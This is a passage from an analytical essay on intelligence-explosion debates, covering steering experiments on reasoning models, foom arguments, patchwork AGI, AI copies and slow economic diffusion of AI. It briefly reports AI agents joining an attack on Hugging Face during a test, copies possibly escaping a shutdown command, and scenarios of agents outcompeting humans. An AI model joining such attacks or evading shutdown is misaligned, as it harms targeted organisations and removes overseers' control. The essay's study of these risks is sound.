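Gemini also estimated how many speakers each text seemed to contain and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini identified seven perspectives, including an inventive one and one critical of words that weren't in the original. The apparent speakers in reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and emotional stability, but less in conscientiousness, than those in ordinary models.

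Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could count speakers by giving it 1,196 human debates with the names removed. Its counts correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It matched 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would also find several speakers in the notes of one person thinking aloud, which is the most worrying potential error here.

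### Changing the model from inside

Counting behaviours cannot show that they improve the answers, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and a program that splits the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, or recurring patterns. One feature becomes active at words that express surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about 66% of its appearances in ordinary text are in conversations. They added this feature to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model wrote.

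The task was an arithmetic game called Countdown. For example, given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Adding it also led to more questions, changes of approach and checks of results in the model's reasoning.

This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but it is less clear how much conversation itself matters. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features gave accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than amplifying random non-conversational ones, so most of the large gain seems to come from something particular to surprise. A model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" may be more likely to look for a mistake, which helps in a game of trial and error with or without a second speaker.

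Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically. They estimated that about three-quarters of the effect did not pass through the four checking and planning habits they measured. That portion is not necessarily social, though, because it includes the effects of any other changes the feature caused.

They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same game. It received 90% of its reward for correct answers, 10% for the right format and nothing for sounding like a conversation. Over 250 rounds, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and contradictions became more common, and by round 120 the model was referring to itself as "we". Changes of view increased until about round 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation of competing approaches hardly increased.

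In a final experiment, models studied worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, then went through the same reward training. After 40 rounds, the Qwen model that had studied dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one that had studied monologues. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues, so the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

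### Several perspectives or one learned style?

The simplest alternative is that the models learned a style of writing that helps them find errors. Human text is full of people asking questions, objecting and changing their minds. If such passages tend to lead to correct answers, training on correct answers will make the passages more common. The personality scores also fit this explanation, because a judge will rate a sentence that expresses doubt as anxious and one that corrects a mistake as disagreeable.

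A single network produces the whole text, and it can draw on everything it has written so far when it calculates each new word fragment. The apparent speakers therefore cannot have private information or independent opinions, which are two of the main reasons human groups outperform individuals. They can still try different approaches, which may be enough to help with a puzzle.

A better test would compare dialogues with monologues that contain just as many checks, abandoned attempts and changes of approach. If models still learned faster from the dialogues, the conversational form itself would matter. Another test would have two copies of a model check each other's answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. If they found many more errors than two "voices" within one text, that would suggest the voices are less independent than separate reasoners.

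Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. Evans and colleagues are less cautious and call it "a community conversation". Clark (2026), in his newsletter, *Import AI 444*, goes further and takes the result as one of several signs that language models are "becoming alive", because they need to represent other minds to solve hard problems. But a novelist also represents many minds and remains one person. The experiments show that a model reasons better when it questions itself, but they do not show that it contains several thinkers.

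The study would be weak evidence for a plural intelligence explosion even if it did, because a machine that reasons by internal debate can still be one machine that pulls far ahead of everyone else. The debate would make it more capable without giving anyone outside it a share in its power.

### One project or a whole economy?

The older debate was more about power than the structure of thought. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". Their main exchange took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, according to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

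Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his position, many people invent and improve technologies that others build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. No inventor can stay far ahead for long, because useful ideas spread and everyone depends on what others make. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite its own design could keep its gains to itself and reinvest them without waiting for the wider economy.

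Whether one mind pulls far ahead depends largely on how long others take to catch up. Suppose rivals can copy every advance after three months. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is only about 19% more capable than its rivals. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. But if AI also speeds up copying, so that the delay is always a quarter of the doubling time, the lead stays at about 19% however fast capability grows.

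Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI based on deep learning had become general much earlier than he had told Hanson to expect. This weakens his picture of a small group with a brilliant design. But it doesn't support Hanson's picture of a whole economy of inventors either, since only a few companies have the resources to train the leading models.

### Civilisation or the individual brain

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes language, books, tools and other people. A gifted person raised ten thousand years ago would have accomplished little by modern standards. By the same reasoning, civilisation would build superhuman AI over a long period, and no single AI could then design a greater one, just as no single person can.

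In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky mainly asks why Chollet's argument does not also prove that people could never far surpass chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also live in groups and depend on their surroundings, but no group of them has built a rocket, so the difference must lie at least partly in the individual brain. This point also counts against Evans and colleagues, whose account of earlier leaps leaves almost no room for improvements in the brain itself.

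Yudkowsky then disputed the assumption that no single system can outdo what civilisation has achieved together. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero, after three days of playing the board game Go against itself, surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many centuries. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. In his view, a thousand brains together are not as powerful as one brain a thousand times the power, because speech is a slow and narrow connection between them.

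These examples apply less well to science than to games. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules and could play as many games as its computers allowed, whereas scientists often have to wait for real-world results. The chess players had to vote on each move, which is a poor way to carry out a long plan. Chollet would also have pointed out that civilisation built AlphaGo Zero. Still, the examples show that a single system can overtake a collective in a field where it can learn quickly on its own.

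The two men also disagreed about how much it would help to have faster brains. Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but had to use ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. He was accepting Chollet's point that the surroundings matter, since 95% of the extra speed would be lost, but the acceleration would still be enormous.

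Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, supports Chollet by pointing out that people already design machines using software that makes calculations no person could make. He borrows Ramez Naam's example of the chip maker Intel, which has used its own technology to develop better technology for decades without an abrupt explosion. But people have remained an essential and slow part of that process, and the forecasts of an explosion concern what would happen if that changed.

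### Services, collectives and networks

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many lesser intellects whose overall performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or group. He thought such a collective might become a single unified intellect if its members were integrated closely enough.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) preferred the term "intelligence expansion", which covers both sudden explosions and gradual growth. They saw it as a continuous process that began when our ancestors first made tools. They imagined people, machines and organisations forming and dissolving alliances, and thought that the connections between them would shape society more than the abilities of any one member. They also assumed enough abundance that nobody would have to compete for the means of survival. Without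 that abundance, a diverse world could just as easily be violent.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services made the idea more practical. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional AGI Safety* that Drexler considered superintelligent abilities more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one general agent. One service might design chips while another tests software. Drexler also expected such services to automate AI research, which would create a feedback loop without any single machine improving itself.

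Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general by itself. Each task would go to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, much as a team can divide up a financial analysis.

Their reasons are mostly economic. The best general model costs more than many tasks are worth, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist. Shared technical standards also make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. These reasons are a firmer basis for a forecast than an analogy with evolution, but they depend on prices and on the weaknesses of single agents, both of which change quickly. Tomašev and colleagues noted, for example, that most models could not yet handle three-hour software tasks,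 but within months METR measured models completing much longer ones. If one model does nearly everything well and cheaply, businesses have less reason to assemble a patchwork of specialists.

A patchwork could also be hard to notice. Developers can test a single model before release, but nobody releases a network that forms when separate companies' agents begin to trade. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for tightly connected clusters that persist. Such monitoring is not yet standard in proposals for governing agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for an economy of agents, acknowledges that its system monitors individual agents and pairs but cannot detect such a cluster.

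### When copies count as one

Whether a group is one mind or many becomes a practical problem when its members are copies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted that an AI could be copied and its copies could act in parallel. It also warned that a command to shut down the original may not reach copies running elsewhere.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that it makes little difference whether we imagine "a hundred agents or a single agency" if the whole pursues its goals coherently. Copies of one model have advantages in acting coherently. Tomašev and colleagues point out that they can exchange information very quickly, that their common origin reduces conflict within the group, and that one coordinator can speak to every member without layers of managers.

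However, copies with the same weights do not always act as one, because they may have different instructions or have seen different things. During the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents then using the message board joined in, but at least one refused. How coherently copies act therefore has to be measured in each case.

It helps to separately count the running agents, the models behind them and the organisations that direct them. The swarm that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had roughly 10,000 agents, but they ran on one model and belonged to one company. Evans and colleagues could describe it as a society, though in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky it would be a single project. A company with a million such agents could outpace every rival, in which case the plural thesis and the fear of one dominant project would both be correct.

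Copies also create a difficulty for the institutions that Evans and colleagues recommend. They compare today's main method of shaping AI behaviour, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would add equivalents of courts, markets and government departments. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and AI systems in different branches of government would check one another. They think an agent's identity matters less than whether it can perform its role, much as a court needs a judge and a jury, whoever they are.

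AI systems that check one another also need to make different mistakes, just as a court needs a judge who is independent of the prosecutor. Suppose three AI auditors each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies, and a shared blind spot causes half of each one's misses, all three miss the same violation about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. An institution full of copies could therefore look like a system of checks and balances while providing few real checks. Evans and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking for systems with distinct values, but different values are not enough if the underlying models make the same mistakes.

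### A society can also grow explosively

AI executives told Axios in August 2026 that machines were starting to accelerate their own evolution, which is a claim about speed. Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here", but their claim is mainly about the number of minds involved. They give no growth rate or date, and their comparison with a city doesn't imply one, because cities can grow over centuries or in a few decades.

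The growth equation for research is equally neutral, since it counts the total amount of research labour, whether that comes from one mind or a million. How the researchers are organised affects λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more of them work at once. Suppose β, the rising difficulty, is 0.7. With λ at 0.6, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% longer than the last, and progress slows. If better teams and institutions raise λ to 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% less time, and progress accelerates. So if Evans and colleagues are right that social organisation is the key to more powerful AI, improving it could help cause a runaway.

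Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that their patchwork might become general slowly, as agents gain skills one at a time, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. In the second case, a society of modest specialists could produce the abrupt change people usually associate with a single machine.

An intelligence explosion among many minds would not necessarily be gentler for people than one in a single mind. Hutter imagined a society of software agents that live in a virtual world and keep getting faster. Human outsiders could record what the agents did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could observe only rough statistics. If the agents used a fixed amount of matter more and more efficiently, people might lose contact with them. If the agents converted ever more matter into computers, people would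 have to compete with them for resources, and Hutter expected people to lose. In his scenario, the agents could disagree, trade and follow fashions among themselves, but that would not protect the people outside.

Evans and colleagues expect people to stay "in the loop" as members of groups that combine human and machine abilities. That is possible, but they give no reason why it should last. If people are the slowest members of a group that competes with others, the group gains by consulting them less. Tomašev and colleagues describe one possible result, a network in which agents set goals and coordinate work while people do the specialised or physical tasks that agents still cannot.

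## How fast does a society absorb a jump in capability?

A machine, or a society of machines, could become far more capable within months and still take years to change most people's work. People who predict a single leap often treat the gain in capability and the change in work as one event. The history of electricity and current surveys suggest that ordinary businesses change slowly, but the laboratories where an intelligence explosion would start don't have to wait for those businesses to change.

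### From invention to changed work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages, using examples from programming.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
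| Product | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much it helps users | The model is capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | People have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model that passes the bar exam may be of limited use to lawyers, because their daily work differs from answering exam questions.

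Narayanan's figures also show how little a better model can achieve if people rarely use it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which he estimated would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. That implies people were about 25% more productive while using it. If AI had done all of that work instantly, it would have freed at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, but it is still true that beyond a certain point, only wider use can raise output much further.

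### Electric motors in American factories

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made factory electrification the standard example of such a delay. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, even if a different order would have suited the work better.

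A motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, according to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. Owners went on to use motors in three ways:

1. One large motor replaced the steam engine and turned the old shafts. In 1895, a single motor at a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms like this.
2. Several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so the others could stand still.
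3. Every machine had its own motor.

Individual motors made the shafts unnecessary. Owners could build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the rest.

The table compares the spread of motors with output per hour of work, using an index that Devine reprints.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
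|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 72% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied half of factory power, yet productivity was growing more slowly than in the age of steam. Productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about four decades after the first factory motor.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners had little to gain from scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations took over from generators in individual factories. In the 1920s, power was cheap and investors were willing to fund construction, so companies built new factories around individual motors.

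Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as the new factories made it possible.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor applied this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if models keep improving quickly.

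One reason they give for slow adoption is safety. Prospect describes their research on hospital systems that are meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use. Another reason is the number of unusual situations a product has to handle, which is the main reason self-driving cars took so long. Developers often discover such situations only once a product is in use, so slow adoption also slows its improvement.

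People were slow to adopt reasoning models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users chose these models on a given day, although they were far better at hard problems. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI built automatic switching between models into GPT-5, which suggests that a change to a product can remove much of the obstacle to adoption at once.

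Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that an AI can't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. A cleverer model would not by itself change the rules on medical malpractice or modernise air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

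Narayanan later gave this exception more weight. He had told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would follow the same patterns as other advances. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference speech, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

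*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. That is true, but it concerns how much AI will eventually change society, not how soon.

A more serious problem is their claim that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Hugging Face couldn't avoid that risk by refusing to buy a system it didn't trust, as a hospital can.

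### Many small jumps

In a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubted that smooth gains in capability would produce smooth economic growth, because other technologies haven't worked that way. Businesses adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be worth the cost, and productivity in that line of work then rises very quickly but briefly. Smith cited research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines, and called these bursts "little local Singularities".

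Many small jumps can add up to gradual growth. Suppose an economy has many industries of equal size, and each becomes 50% more productive in the year it passes its threshold. If they pass it at an even rate over 20 years, total output rises each year by 2.5% of its original level. That could look unremarkable in national statistics, even though each industry changed within a single year. If the industries pass it over five years instead, the yearly rise is 10%.

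The factories of the 1920s were closer to the second case. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. These groups had all gained access to the same cheap power and factory designs. AI might bring jumps in many industries at once for a similar reason, since a developer can give every customer a better model on the same day. But customers still have to change how they work, and some can do that much sooner than others. For example, a software company can test AI-written code automatically, while a hospital is responsible for each mistake.

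### How widely businesses use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By July the share was about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that around the turn of the year firms had expected 22% within six months. They were almost exactly right, so adoption looks more like steady growth than a leap.

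Larger firms are more likely to use AI. On Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard, which runs to August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms use it, compared with over a third of the largest. At the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Comparisons with earlier years can mislead because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). That month, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had slipped to 11%. The new question soon gave 32%. Firms can hardly have tripled their use in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording.

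Measured adoption also depends on whether researchers survey firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that use AI with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Many people probably use a chatbot for work without their employer counting it.

Far fewer businesses have reorganised their work around AI than have started using it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. People who sign up for business training may be keener than most to try new tools. But there were signs of deeper use. Among businesses with AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

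### Does it raise output?

So far, most executives have seen little effect from AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the companies used some form of AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025, and the average gain was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected none. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the most capable agents came out.

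In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest one reason why wide use of AI may add little output. Earlier technologies have often already sped up the tasks that AI takes over, while regulation and other outside limits still slow the rest of the work.

Competition can also cancel out the gains, as they think happens in legal services and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more documents, for instance, neither gets an advantage, and the court has more to read.

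### Users and revenue

There is also good evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after the product's release. Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed its first 100 million users to a burst of curiosity, because the total apparently only doubled over the following year. Curiosity alone can hardly explain growth to 800 million. Their other objection, that user counts don't measure how much people use the product, still stands, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user.

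Revenue is a better measure of how much people value AI, since customers have to pay. Mint put the whole industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in November 2025. By the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Businesses don't increase their spending this quickly on something they hardly use. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and a company may pay for AI for years before it learns to use it well, as factory owners did with motors.

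### A laboratory doesn't have to wait

The most important users of AI for an intelligence explosion are its developers. They can try a new model before anyone else can buy it, they know its weaknesses, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use it on their own programs. Electric motors took thirty years to go from under 5% of factory power to nearly 80%, while Claude's share of Anthropic's new code went from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. The two shares measure different things, and more code doesn't mean proportionately faster research, but the contrast shows how quickly one organisation can adopt its own tool.

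Laboratories do depend on adoption for revenue. If customers stopped buying, the laboratories would eventually have to buy fewer chips, and the economic part of the feedback loop would weaken. Revenue was growing fast enough in 2026 that this was not yet much of a constraint.

Slow diffusion is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that an abrupt gain in capability would transform ordinary life just as abruptly. It also makes it less likely that one developer could quickly turn a technical lead into a dominant share of the world economy by selling its services, because customers would need time to make use of them. But it has no bearing on whether returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate, whether capability might jump inside a laboratory, or whether there would be one dominant system or many.

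Slow absorption also undermines one argument for a gentle transition. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before much stronger ones arrived, giving people time to adapt. If businesses and governments absorb each generation of AI slowly while laboratories use it at once, the strongest systems could arrive when society has barely adjusted to the weaker ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the three authors who expect a society of minds, shares some of this concern. In August 2026, Axios quoted him as saying that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".
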